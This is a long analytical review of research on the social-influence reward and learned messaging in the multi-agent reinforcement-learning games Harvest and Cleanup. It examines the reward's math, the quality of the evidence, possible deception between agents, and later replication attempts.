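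The researchers tested these methods in three two-player games, with 15 training runs of 2,000 episodes and 50 rounds per episode. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, each player does best by being bold while the other yields, but both do worst if neither yields. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best token method produced mutual cooperation more than 87 per cent of the time, and variants in which agents adjusted the token's value themselves reached 73 to 83 per cent. Agents soon stopped giving gifts that came out of their own rewards, and gifts from an allowance brought only brief periods of cooperation in that game.

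RIAL agents could send two bits per round, with no effect on anyone's reward. Their results differed between the games.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, they mostly defected and earned only marginally more than agents without a channel.
- In the stag hunt, many learned to hunt after seeing the other hunt. The paper calls this a partial success in one place and a success in another.
- In Chicken, they settled into a pattern in which one agent exploited the other, and inequality came close to its maximum.

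Kölle and colleagues conclude that messages without incentives help only when the players' interests partly align. The circle game results agree with this, but the experiment can't show why RIAL failed in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents remembered the previous round and had a discount factor of 0.9, so they were probably patient enough for retaliation to sustain cooperation. There may have been a useful code that they never found. The researchers measured rewards and actions but not what the symbols conveyed, and as Lowe and colleagues showed, symbols can match the sender's actions without affecting other agents.

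The learners were also unusual in that each was a small quantum circuit that the researchers simulated on an ordinary computer. The RIAL version used six quantum bits and the version without messages used two, so the extra capacity alone could explain a marginal improvement. Kölle and colleagues also ran the circuits on Harvest, but only to test whether they could learn it. They switched off the beam and described no message channel. The circuits did worse than an ordinary neural network and, for long stretches of training, worse than acting at random. The study therefore doesn't show whether either RIAL or tokens would help in Harvest.

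Tokens would be harder to use there, because a harvester that finds fewer apples than it expected often can't tell which agents took them and might send its −1 to an agent that had held back.

### Failure to learn, or a good reason for silence

Researchers could use Noukhovitch and colleagues' choice between revealing and hiding to find out why a channel in Harvest carries no information. Agent A would stand by a patch that agent B can't see and control a switch that either adds the true number of apples in the patch to B's input or leaves that entry blank. The researchers would first train B with the switch set at random, so that B learns to use the number when it gets one. They would then train A to control the switch, rewarding it only for the apples it picks.

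Agents can't lie with the switch, but they can with symbols, so an agent that reveals the truth through the switch might still send false reports in a code that others trust. The test therefore also needs a condition that uses the scripted code from the cooperative experiments, in which listeners already understand A's symbols and A is free to misuse them. In a third condition, agents would have to invent their symbols from scratch. If the invented symbols carry no information, the other two conditions would help explain why.

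| With the switch, A | With a code that B already understands, A | Likely reason for the empty channel |
|---|---|---|
| reveals | reports honestly | the agents failed to find a code |
| reveals | misreports, until B stops listening | A gains from lying, so B can't trust it |
| hides | misreports or sends noise | A is better off if B doesn't know |

A might also leave the switch on "hide" because the benefit of revealing arrives too late for it to learn from. To test this, the researchers could fix the switch on "reveal" in one set of training runs and on "hide" in another, let all the agents adapt, and compare how many apples A collects. If A collects more with the switch on "reveal" but doesn't choose that setting when it has control, it has failed to learn that revealing benefits it. If A collects more with the switch on "hide", hiding is in its interest.

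The answer may differ between full and thin patches, so the comparison should separate them. If A hides only full patches, B can learn that a blank means a full patch. The researchers would therefore have to check how B responds to a blank before concluding that hiding gives B no information.

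## How does the social-influence reward work?

A sender that gains no apples from being understood has no incentive to develop a code. Jaques and colleagues therefore added a second reward, which an agent receives whenever its action or symbol changes what another agent is likely to do, whether or not either agent gets more apples.

### From a counterfactual to a number

The reward is a variant of the causal influence of communication (CIC), which measures listening by comparing agent B's reactions to each symbol that agent A could have sent. The reward measures the influence of only the symbol that A did send, whereas CIC averages over all of them. A's influence is the distance between B's action probabilities after that symbol and B's average action probabilities over all the symbols, where each symbol is weighted by how likely A was to send it. This average is the best prediction of B's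 behavior without knowing which symbol A sent.

Let o be B's situation, including its LSTM memory. If A sends symbol m, its influence on B is

c(m) = Σₐ p(a | o, m) log [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

Here a runs over B's possible actions at the next step, and p(a | o) is the average, Σₘ p(m | o) p(a | o, m). This distance is called the KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For influence through actions, A's own action x takes the place of the symbol:

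c(x) = Σₐ p(a | o, x) log [p(a | o, x) / p(a | o)]

The average then covers the actions that A could have taken. If A influences several agents, it earns the sum.

Now suppose that B goes north with probability 0.9 after a 3 and 0.1 after a 5, and goes south otherwise. If A sends the two symbols equally often, B's average probability of going north is 0.5, and a 3 earns

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

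Sending a 5 earns the same reward. If A sends a 3 nine times out of ten, B's average rises to 0.82. A 3 then barely moves B away from that average, while a 5 moves B far from it.

| Share of 3s | B's average chance of going north | Influence of a 3 | Influence of a 5 | A's average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.025 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 1.76, if A sent one | 0 |

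If B ignores the symbols, A gets no reward, whatever it sends. The reward is so weak at the start of training because a listener hardly responds then. If B goes north with probability 0.55 after a 3 and 0.45 after a 5, A gets only 0.005 nats for sending either symbol. The reward also gives B no reason to respond more, so by itself it doesn't remove the deadlock between sender and listener.

### The link to mutual information

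A's average influence in a given situation is the mutual information between the symbol it sends and B's next action. Rare symbols earn more reward, so A learns to send them more often. In this example, that leads A toward sending each symbol equally often, where the mutual information is highest.

An algorithm that treats influence as ordinary reward pushes A towards higher mutual information, as long as B's policy and the situation stay fixed. When A changes its habits, it also changes the average that its symbols are compared with, but this second effect cancels out. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed this for a similar reward, and the same algebra works here. When A sends 90 per cent 3s, the mutual information changes with the share of 3s at a rate of 0.025 − 1.24 = −1.21, which is the difference between the two rewards. In training, neither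 B's policy nor the situation stays fixed, and Jaques and colleagues say that whether agents learn to maximise mutual information depends on the learning dynamics.

They rewarded the influence of each particular symbol or action, instead of giving A the same average for all of them, because A can then learn more easily which of its choices had an effect. They also tried other distances, including one that uses only the action B took. After a 3, with the symbols equally common, A would earn ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 if B went north and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 if B went south, which again averages 0.37. The choice of distance made little difference to their results.

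The weights in the average matter more. As with CIC, weights taken from A's own policy miss the influence of a sender that always uses one symbol for a full patch and another for a bare patch. A reward based on those weights would be zero for this perfectly clear code and highest for choosing symbols at random. The published formula avoids this by using the probability of each symbol given B's situation. If B can't see the patch and both conditions are equally common, the reward for each symbol is then 0.37 nats.

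### How much influence counts against apples

The total reward for A at each step is

r = αe + βc

where e is the environmental reward, c is the influence, and α and β are weights. Jaques and colleagues searched for good weights by trying random combinations, and they phased the influence reward in gradually during training. The best setting for messages in Harvest had seven symbols, with α at 1 and β at about 4.8. At that weight, a symbol with an influence of 0.37 nats on one listener brings A about 1.8 points, so one well-heeded symbol is worth nearly two apples.

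In Cleanup, the best setting for messages had α at zero, so the part of the network that chose symbols learned only from the influence reward and not directly from the apples the sender collected.

### Three designs

In the first design, some agents influence others through their actions. The influencers choose their actions first, and the others learn of those choices before acting in the same step. An agent can't be both influencer and influenced, because if two agents reacted to each other in the same step, each choice would depend on the other. The best settings had one influencer among the five agents in Cleanup and three in Harvest. To compute the reward, the training program needs access to the other agents' networks, because it has to run them on actions the influencer didn't take.

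In a small test called Box Trapped, one agent is locked in a box, and the other can open it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents rewarded only for eating apples never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Their influence jumped when they did so. Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but the formula doesn't measure whether the influenced agent benefits. An agent that could lock a free neighbor in a box might also earn the influence reward for doing so.

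The second design uses the message channel. The one-step delay removes the circularity, so every agent can influence every other. The influence reward trains only the output that chooses symbols, not the one that chooses moves. Training still requires access to the listeners' networks to compute how the listeners would have reacted to other symbols.

The third design removes that requirement. Each agent learns a model that predicts what the others will do next from their latest actions and its own view of the grid. It trains the model on what the others actually did. To estimate its influence, it puts alternative actions of its own into the model and compares the predictions.

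| Design | What A could have done differently | When B responds | What A's reward requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | its move | same step | B's network, and a fixed order of moves |
| Messages | its symbol | next step | B's network, and a channel |
| Learned model | its move | next step | a record of B's actions, and a good model |

Unlike the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, agents in these designs don't need to know one another's rewards. The third design is the most realistic for agents with separate owners, but it depends on how accurately each agent models the others. If A always steps forward when it sees an apple, its model has no examples of what B does when A stands still, so its prediction for that case is a guess. To limit such errors, Jaques and colleagues gave A the reward only when B was in its view. They acknowledge that this could encourage agents to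 stay close together, but defend it by noting that people also seek company. In Harvest, though, agents that stay close together are more likely to strip the same patch. The model also predicted reactions to moves, so independent agents would have to learn a model of reactions to symbols to use this method for messages.

### Does an influential message have to be useful?

The formula measures only how much B's behavior changes. Jaques and colleagues argue that in the message design, rewarding this change is enough to make senders informative. B learns its moves only from the environmental reward, so it is free to ignore any sender. If following A's symbols led B to collect fewer apples, B would learn to ignore them, and A would lose its influence. To keep its influence, A has to send information that helps B collect more apples.

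Research on robots supports the premise that listeners respond to signals worth heeding. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes small wheeled robots whose controllers evolved over many generations while they searched for food. When the robots had a compass that pointed to the food, signaling disappeared. Without the compass, a signal that other robots used emerged in only two of three runs, which is a very small sample. The paper also warns that when receivers already have the information, researchers can get communication only by forcing it with bonuses or rules. An influence reward is such a bonus, so in an orchard where agents can already see what they need, it may lead to useless symbols.

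The argument applies only to the message design. B can ignore a symbol, but if A takes an apple that B was about to pick, B has to change direction, and A has influenced B by making it worse off. The argument also fails if B earns a reward for being influenced. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) tested such a reward, in which each agent earns more when its actions affect the other's and when the other's actions affect its own. Jaques and colleagues sometimes also rewarded the influenced agent in their first design, but not in the other two.

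Even with messages, B can respond to symbols that contain no information. Suppose both patches are equally full and B is the only agent looking for one. B loses nothing by going north after a 3 and south after a 5, so it has no reason to stop, and A can earn 0.37 nats per symbol by choosing symbols at random. B can avoid harmful advice by ignoring messages, but the advice it follows may still be useless. Eccles and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the failure of influence rewards in their digit task.

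B also can't always ignore useless input as easily as the argument assumes. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* that messages without new information don't affect learners that keep a separate table entry for each situation, but found that such messages can help or harm learners that use neural networks.

### Lies that a listener tolerates

To keep its influence, A also needs to help B only on average. In the game where the apples are in the north 60 per cent of the time, B does better by following symbols that are right 70 per cent of the time than by always going north. A can therefore mislead B three times in ten, and it can choose the times when it wants the apples for itself.

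*Emergent Communication under Competition* makes a related objection, that Jaques and colleagues assume more influence means better communication, which can fail when agents compete.

B may also follow harmful messages for a while before it learns not to. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of cooperating agents that shared messages while they covered a grid or found paths through it. They then replaced one agent with a selfish one and trained only that agent, so the others could not adapt. The selfish agent learned to send misleading messages and did much better than the cooperating agents. Once the others could learn again, the team recovered its losses. The selfish agent had no influence reward and misled the others to earn more for itself. The deception appeared when agents were competing for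 a limited resource, as they do in a thinned orchard.

Jaques and colleagues argue that a sender has no advantage in lying, because their agents meet repeatedly and a sender that lies would lose its influence over the listener. They note that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

Repetition might not be enough to deter A from lying either, because A has to learn that lying loses B's trust. If B changes only through training, it may take thousands of episodes to stop listening. With a discount factor of 0.99, A's algorithm credits a symbol mainly for rewards in the next few hundred steps. When A sends a false 3, it earns as much influence reward as it would for a true one, and its algorithm can't connect the lie with B's distrust much later. B could punish A sooner if its memory let it stop trusting a sender within the same episode, but B would first have to learn to do this.

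### What helps a listener can empty the orchard

Even if A's symbols are accurate and B benefits from them, the group may still lose. Suppose five agents share a patch with three apples around one empty spot, with 400 steps left in the episode and Melting Pot's regrowth probabilities. If the agents take only the apple that regrows in the empty spot, they get one about every 40 steps, or ten in all. They can also eat the other three at the end, for a total of 13, or 2.6 per agent if shared equally.

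A sends B a symbol that leads B to the patch, and B eats all three apples at once. B gets 3 apples instead of 2.6, so it has good reason to keep listening. The patch then produces nothing more, and the group ends up with 3 apples instead of 13. Discounting would make B's choice even more attractive, because B gets its apples immediately.

A loses 2.6 apples by sending the symbol, which would normally discourage it from doing so. But with the influence weight that worked best in Harvest, A earns about 3.6 points from two steps in which B strongly heeds its symbols. The reward can therefore lead A to reveal something it would otherwise have kept secret, and in this case secrecy would have been better for the other agents too. The same mechanism would reward A for a warning such as "leave the last apple", but only if B had some reason to act on it.

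In cooperative games, agents can also coordinate closely on an inferior outcome. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, built a game in which two agents can rescue one of three targets together. They earn 11 points for the first target, 7 for the second and 5 for the third, but can lose 30 if they choose different ones. Their actions can be equally well correlated whichever target they settle on. Agents trained with two methods that rewarded correlation settled on inferior targets more often than agents trained with the researchers' own method, which strengthened correlation only in the more successful episodes. Neither of those two methods was the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, and the agents had no conflicting interests.

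Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, trained agents in a social dilemma to increase the mutual information between their actions. These agents cooperated more than agents without this goal. Correlation can therefore support restraint, but agents that all rush to the same patch are also highly correlated.

Wang and colleagues proposed measuring the benefit of influence instead of its size. Their "value of interaction" compares the future reward B can expect, given what A has done, with the reward B could expect on average across A's possible situations and actions. With the two equally full patches, A would earn nothing for sending B north or south at random. They tested this in fully cooperative tasks, where a gain for B is also a gain for A. Jaques and colleagues suggested a similar idea for future work, a form of "empathy" in which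 agents would simulate how they affect one another's expected rewards.

In Harvest, this would correct for useless influence, but A would still be rewarded for leading B to the three apples, because B gains from eating them. To discourage that, the reward would have to include the effect on all five agents. A would then need to know or estimate everyone's rewards, which the influence reward was meant to make unnecessary.

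## Did influence-trained messages in Harvest reveal what agents were about to do?

Jaques and colleagues first described their test of the influence reward on messages in *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (2018) and published the final version in 2019. Groups trained with the reward collected far more in Harvest than ordinary groups did, and their symbols matched their own moves more closely. But the researchers compared each symbol with the move the sender made at the same step. The sender had already made that move by the time a listener received the symbol, so the match doesn't show that the symbols revealed what the sender would do next.

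### The agents and the control group

The experiment compared three kinds of groups, each with five agents that had separate networks. Ordinary groups had no channel. Control groups had a channel, and their agents learned which symbols to send from environmental reward alone. In the influence groups, agents also earned the influence reward for their symbols.

All the agents learned by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard method at the time. An A3C agent learns a policy and an estimate of the reward to expect from its current situation. A move becomes more likely in similar situations if the rewards that follow it exceed the estimate, and less likely if they fall short. Agents with a channel had a second policy and a second estimate for their symbols. "Asynchronous" means that many copies of the game run at once and each contributes updates to the agent's network. Hughes and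 colleagues, who used the same method, ran 24 copies.

Jaques and colleagues used random search to choose settings for each kind of group, then trained each kind five times from different random starting points. The influence groups did best with seven symbols in Harvest and nine in Cleanup.

The researchers tuned each kind of group separately, so the influence and control groups differed in more than the influence reward. In Harvest, the best influence setting had an entropy bonus on moves about thirteen times as large as the control's, and its learning rate started at less than a third of the control's. Separate tuning is a fair way to find out which method can do better, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the influence reward. In the published list of best settings, the control's vocabulary size and the entropy bonus on its symbols are blank. If that bonus was high, it could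 have kept the control's symbols random.

The influence groups had more settings to tune, including the weight on influence and how quickly it was phased in, so the search had more chances to find a lucky combination. To guard against this, Jaques and colleagues gave every method an equally large search over the shared settings and compared the five best settings for each method, with five runs of each. The influence groups stayed ahead, so their lead doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

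### What the groups collected

The table gives the final collective returns, including those for the two designs in which agents influenced others through their moves.

| Training | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no channel | 485 | 89 |
| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 750 | 275 |
| Influence through messages | 951 | 166 |
| Influence through actions, no channel | 1,073 | 190 |
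| Influence with a learned model of others, no channel | 588 | 392 |

In Harvest, agents that influenced one another through messages earned nearly twice as much as ordinary agents. The table omits the control because Jaques and colleagues showed its results only as a learning curve. That curve ends below that of the influence groups, but without a final figure it is hard to tell how much of the 466-point gain came from the channel and how much from the influence reward.

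The agents with the highest return in Harvest had no communication channel, so a group can do better without a learned code than with one. This doesn't prove that symbols are a worse means of influence than actions, because the two designs differ in other ways. For example, agents in the action design were shown the influencers' moves before choosing their own.

The previous best scores, from agents with inequity aversion, were 750 in Harvest and 275 in Cleanup. None of the three influence designs beat both. Agents with a learned model of others beat the Cleanup score but reached only 588 in Harvest, and the other two designs beat only the Harvest score. Jaques and colleagues nevertheless wrote, while discussing the agents with a learned model, that agents with influence did better than the previous best scores. In an appendix, they wrote more accurately that influence agents did better "in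 several cases".

The researchers considered their agents' scores even more impressive because these agents, unlike inequity-averse ones, can't see one another's rewards. But the message design requires access to the listeners' networks, which separate owners might be even less willing to share than rewards.

### Apples, fines and missing harvesters

A higher return in Harvest can come from more apples or fewer fines. The gap between 951 and 750 is 201 points, about the total lost to four hits with the beam at 51 points each. The inequity-averse agents lost huge amounts to fines, so they may have picked as many apples as the influence agents and still ended with a lower return.

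This is a less likely explanation for the lead over ordinary agents. An ordinary agent loses a point each time it fires and gains nothing directly, so it probably learns to fire rarely. The extra 466 points would then come mostly from apples, which suggests that the orchard stayed productive for longer. The average time at which agents picked their apples would have shown this more clearly, but Jaques and colleagues compared total returns and returns weighted by equality.

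Like Hughes and colleagues before them, they also excluded every Harvest run in which one agent had failed to learn to pick apples. Four harvesters can keep an orchard alive more easily than five, as Willis and colleagues later found in Commons Harvest, so a run with one incompetent agent can have a very high return even if the other four have learned no restraint. If they had kept such runs, a method could have outscored the others by preventing an agent from learning.

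The rule is sensible, but it catches only the extreme case. An agent that picks a few apples and wanders for the rest of the episode reduces the pressure on the orchard almost as much, and its run stays in the results. This possibility matters most for the score of 1,073, because in that design the influence reward also trained the agents' moves, and three of the five agents in Harvest earned it. If they spent part of their time influencing others instead of harvesting, the orchard had fewer full-time harvesters. In the message design, the influence reward trained only the choice of symbols, so agents had no such reason to neglect the apples.

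As another check, Jaques and colleagues multiplied each group's total return by one minus the Gini coefficient. If four agents earn 250 each and the fifth earns nothing, the Gini coefficient is 0.2 and the return of 1,000 counts as 800. The influence agents still scored higher. But the penalty is mild, because the group's total return may rise by more than a quarter when one agent stops harvesting, which would outweigh the penalty.

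A further experiment shows that total return can be a poor measure of cooperation. The researchers trained agents to value others' rewards at 0.85 times their own. Collective returns rose in both games, but individual rewards were extremely unequal. Across all the Cleanup settings they tried, no group with a return above 20 had all five agents earning more than zero.

The return figures are also less certain than the error bars suggest. The bars show 99.5 per cent confidence intervals over five runs, which the researchers computed within a sliding window along the learning curve. Neighboring points on a curve tend to be similar, so the intervals are too narrow if each point was counted as a separate observation.

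### Did the symbols match plans or present moves?

Jaques and colleagues measured the messages' speaker consistency, which is high when each symbol corresponds to one of the sender's actions and vice versa. The influence agents scored higher than the control agents. They concluded that influence agents communicate more clearly about their own actions, and that their messages are therefore more meaningful.

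The control strengthens this result. Lowe and colleagues showed that symbols can match actions by accident when one network produces both, even if the part that chooses symbols never learns. The control agents had the same shared layers, so such an accident should have raised their score too. Something in the influence agents' training brought their symbols and actions closer together, but it may not have been the reward, because the two groups' settings were tuned separately.

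A closer match is still weak evidence that messages reveal plans, because both parts of the measure compare a symbol with the action taken in the same step. An agent could score high by reporting each move as it makes it, and B would receive each report one step too late to anticipate the move.

Such a report can help B predict A's next move if A moves in a regular way. Suppose that A steps forward half the time and sends a 3 whenever it does. After stepping forward, A does so again with probability 0.8, and after doing anything else, it steps forward with probability 0.2. The symbol then reduces B's uncertainty about whether A will step forward next from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. But if B saw the earlier step, the symbol adds nothing. If B was too far away to see it, B can use the symbol to guess A's next move, but the symbol still reports only the past. A would send the same 3 whether it was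 about to walk on or turn back.

The messages may match actions only because both depend on what the agent sees. If A usually sends a 3 and steps forward when it sees apples ahead, the 3 will correlate with stepping forward. Speaker consistency is the same whether the 3 means "apples ahead" or "I am stepping forward", and A would earn the influence reward with either meaning as long as B responds to it. A researcher could separate the two by looking at cases where A sees apples and leaves them alone. If A still sends a 3 in those cases, the symbol refers to the apples.

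Later accounts can make the measure seem broader than it was. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) correctly treats it as a measure of signaling, but credits Jaques and colleagues with a formula for the mutual information between a message and everything the sender has seen and done up to that step. Eccles and colleagues used this quantity for their signaling loss. Even the broader formula includes nothing after the current step, so a high value wouldn't show that the message predicts what the sender does afterwards.

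Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their measures of coordination cover only two consecutive steps and would miss a message that takes several symbols to convey. A plan to leave a patch unfolds over many steps, so the experiment can't rule out that agents used some symbols to signal such a plan. To test this, the researchers would have had to compare an agent's symbols with its later harvesting, after accounting for what the listener could already see.

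### The moments when listeners responded

The researchers measured listening by instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another agent's action at the next step. The control agents scored almost zero. The influence agents scored high only when the researchers counted just the steps on which influence was at least average. An agent's influence exceeded its own average on fewer than 10 per cent of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

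Jaques and colleagues interpreted this as selective listening, in which influencers keep sending information about their own actions and listeners act on it only when it is useful to them. That is plausible in Harvest, where an agent in the middle of a full patch has no use for another agent's report. But the scores provide little independent support for this interpretation.

The researchers chose moments of high influence, which is a problem because influence is high when the sender's symbol strongly changes the listener's action probabilities. A relationship between symbols and actions is therefore unsurprising at those moments.

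Suppose B responds to A on 8 per cent of steps, going north with probability 0.9 after A sends a 3 and 0.1 after A sends a 5. On all other steps, B ignores A and goes north half the time. If the two symbols are equally common, the mutual information is 0.53 bits on the steps when B responds and about 0.003 bits over the whole episode. The same agents could therefore appear to coordinate closely or hardly at all, depending on which steps the researcher includes. A score near zero over a whole episode doesn't prove that agents ignored each other's messages, even for the control agents.

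The high scores suggest that B tended to respond to a given symbol in the same way each time, as it would in a code with stable meanings. If B had gone north after some 3s and south after others, its responses would have cancelled out. But the scores don't show what the symbols meant.

Small samples can inflate the scores too. Even if symbols and actions are unrelated, some combinations will occur more often than others by chance, which raises the score. With seven symbols and eight actions, all about equally common, the expected error is roughly 0.02 nats from 1,000 steps and 0.2 nats from 100. Reporting only the highest score among the twenty pairs increases the error further. With 100 steps per pair and no real relationship between symbols and actions, the highest score would be around 0.3 nats. Pooling many episodes reduces the error, but for any given number of episodes, using a tenth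 of the steps makes it about ten times as large.

The control's near-zero score suggests that the error was small when the researchers used all the steps. Shuffling the symbols among the influential moments and recomputing the highest score would be a suitable check for those moments. Even if the true score is well above the shuffled one, it may describe only one of the twenty sender-listener pairs, and the agents in the other nineteen could be ignoring each other.

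Two agents that see the same patch can score high on this measure without either listening, although Lowe and colleagues list a high score as sufficient evidence of listening. The influence values are better evidence because they come from testing how the listener's network responds to other symbols. A nonzero value therefore means that the symbol affected at least the listener's action probabilities. Since agents exceeded their average influence on fewer than a tenth of steps, the effect was probably close to zero most of the time and large on rare occasions.

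### Did listeners collect more because of the messages?

To test whether the messages helped agents that heeded them, Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of settings and random starting points for both games. They compared how much agents were influenced with how much environmental reward they earned. The correlation was 0.34 in Harvest and 0.67 in Cleanup. Both are unlikely to be due to chance, since unrelated quantities would show so strong a correlation less than one time in a thousand.

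In Harvest, influence and reward are only loosely related. The correlation is 0.34, so influence accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in reward, compared with about 45 per cent in Cleanup. With 100 independent observations, the 95 per cent interval for the Harvest correlation would run from about 0.15 to 0.50. Messages may be more useful in Cleanup because an agent at the river often can't see whether any apples have grown, which could explain the stronger relationship there.

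The researchers regarded the correlation as evidence that senders had transmitted useful information. Useful messages would produce such a correlation, and it counts against the possibility that influence mostly harmed listeners. But differences in training settings could also produce it. For example, agents with a badly chosen learning rate might learn little, pick 40 apples each and hardly react to anything in their input, including messages, while agents with a good learning rate might pick 190 each and react to everything. Across the two settings, agents that respond more to messages would then earn more, even if no message ever helped anyone find or save an apple. The researchers normalized the figures, but this would remove the effect only if they did it separately within each setting.

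The influence could also be a result of the reward. An agent that stays in a productive part of the orchard has more choices than one in a bare patch, so a symbol can more easily change its move. It also picks more apples, regardless of the symbol it receives.

A direct test would have required only a small addition to the training program, which already calculated how listeners would react to other symbols. The researchers could have continued an episode from an influential moment, once with the real symbol and once with a substitute, and compared how many apples the listener went on to collect. Counting everyone's apples would also show whether the symbol had helped the group. The correlation doesn't settle that question even if it is causal, because a listener in a commons can do well by reaching the last apples before the others.

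### What an agent revealed by moving

The most concrete example of one agent informing another comes from Cleanup, where it happened through movement, without symbols. The influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while other agents kept moving as they waited. In a moment the researchers picked out, the influencer could see the whole apple patch, but an agent that had been cleaning the river could not. The influencer turned left, away from the patch. It would have gone right if apples had appeared, so the cleaner could infer that none had grown and that it was too early to leave the river.

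These movements come closer to revealing a plan than anything the researchers showed the symbols doing. An agent that heads for the patch will reach the apples several steps later, and an agent that sees it set off can respond in the meantime. Movement is also harder to fake, because the influencer would have to stay away from apples it could eat to give the impression that none had grown, whereas it could send a false symbol without giving up any apples.

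It is less clear whether the cleaner responded because the signal was useful. In the best settings for this design in Cleanup, the influenced agents also earned a reward for being influenced. The example probably comes from a group with those settings, in which case the cleaner had a reason to react to the influencer's movements even when doing so brought it no apples. The best settings for Harvest did not include this reward.

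Jaques and colleagues reported a similar effect in Harvest, but both moments they described in detail are from Cleanup. This matters because the two games reward different responses. In Cleanup, a cleaner that learns that apples have grown can come and eat, and the next apples depend on the state of the river. In Harvest, an agent that moves only toward apples shows the others where the remaining apples are, and they may leave that patch to it or try to get there first.

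## Has the benefit of influence rewards held up in later work?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with learned messages in Harvest. Later researchers have mostly let agents influence one another through their moves rather than messages, often only as a baseline for a new method. They report benefits that are smaller or slower to appear than the original ones.

### The public version of the games

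Jaques helped write *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), a public version of Harvest and Cleanup, so that researchers outside DeepMind could train agents in the two games. Hughes and two other DeepMind researchers helped with the reproduction.

The documentation has learning curves for both games but no claim to match the original scores. The curves come from agents trained with untuned settings using PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update can change an agent's policy. Jaques and colleagues used A3C, which the documentation lists as untested. That note was still in a copy that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates to August 2022. The public games may well behave like the originals, but the documentation gives no A3C score to check this against.

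It explains how to train five agents that each learn a model of the others, as in the third influence design, but it doesn't mention a message channel. Anyone who wanted to retest the learned symbols would probably have had to build the channel first, which may be one reason later tests left it out.

### Heemskerk's null result

Hugo Heemskerk also worked on the public code. In his master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), he combined two extra rewards, curiosity and empowerment, in the hope of speeding up training. Curiosity typically rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicted badly, and empowerment rewards it for having control over what happens next. Influence over other agents is a social form of empowerment.

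He trained several types of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without the extra rewards. Under PPO, he found no conclusive evidence that the rewards changed the results. He also found that PPO could not succeed in Harvest at all.

Heemskerk probably used the learned-model design, since it is the one in the public code and he mentions no messages in his summary. If so, his thesis is evidence about influence through moves, not about learned symbols.

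He limits both findings to agents whose settings he hadn't tuned. This limit matters a lot because Jaques and colleagues found their reward weights by random search, and the best weights differed sharply between the two games. With an arbitrary weight, the influence reward could be too weak to affect behavior or so strong that agents neglect the apples.

How strongly the Harvest result counts against influence rewards also depends on why PPO failed there. If the agents barely learned to pick apples, the influence reward had little to improve. But if they picked well and stripped the orchard, the influence reward failed to solve the problem it is meant to solve.

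Tuning each method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) chose the settings for each method by trying them in two training runs. With the settings it picked, plain PPO agents with memory collected three apples in Cleanup, a baseline so low that almost any new reward would look good against it.

The original gain and Heemskerk's null result can both be right. The influence reward may help when its settings suit the game and have no noticeable effect otherwise. If so, getting the benefit requires a new search for suitable settings in each new harvesting game.

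### Comparisons by other researchers

Three other papers compare the influence reward with different methods. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) proposes agents that learn to reward one another. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lets agents reward or punish one another by giving up some of their own reward, and encourages agents that behave alike in the game to reward and punish alike. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compares several existing methods under the same conditions.

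| | Set-up | Result for the influence reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* | Cleanup, 5 agents, scores taken from earlier papers | 200 after 300 million steps, against about 250 after 160 million for inequity aversion |
| Dong and colleagues | Cleanup and Harvest, 5 training runs | needed about 100 million samples, against about 5 million for their own method |
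| Heemskerk | Cleanup and Harvest, PPO, not tuned | no conclusive effect |
| Xiang and colleagues | Cleanup and Harvest, 5 agents, PPO, tuned, up to 1 million steps | marginal gain in Cleanup, no substantial difference in Harvest |

The first comparison is the weakest because it relies on published curves for influence and inequity aversion, with no new training of influence agents. The score of 200 apparently comes from the basic design, in which agents influence each other through actions. The learned-model design had scored higher than inequity aversion in the same game, so using its curve instead would have reversed the ranking.

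Xiang and colleagues came closest to a fair retest, because they tuned each method separately. Their influence agents used the learned-model design, without a communication channel, and all five earned the reward for influencing any agent in view.

In Cleanup, these agents did slightly better than plain PPO agents and about as well as agents rewarded for curiosity. So the small gain may have come from having an extra reason to try new behavior, rather than from influence in particular. In Harvest, the methods finished with similar results, except that the one in which all the agents shared a single network did significantly worse.

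The Harvest result is less surprising given the original study, where the learned-model design raised the collective return in Harvest by only about a fifth, a gain that is easy to miss. But the design more than quadrupled the return in Cleanup, and a difference that large should be visible even in a small experiment. Xiang and colleagues therefore cast the most doubt on the Cleanup result.

Xiang's agents may not have trained for long enough. They trained for one million steps, which is 500 episodes in the study's version of Cleanup and 1,000 in its version of Harvest. The agents of Perolat and colleagues were too unskilled to empty the orchard for roughly their first 900 episodes. PPO agents may learn at a different speed, but if the timing was at all similar, Xiang's agents had barely reached the tragedy of the commons that influence rewards were meant to prevent. Xiang's study also reported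 each method's best point in training, which in Harvest could come before the agents became good at picking.

They deliberately kept training short because they think agents in the real world will have to adapt from little experience. Their result is decent evidence that influence doesn't help quickly. But if Dong and colleagues are right that influence needs about 100 million samples, it is poor evidence about how well influence agents would eventually perform.

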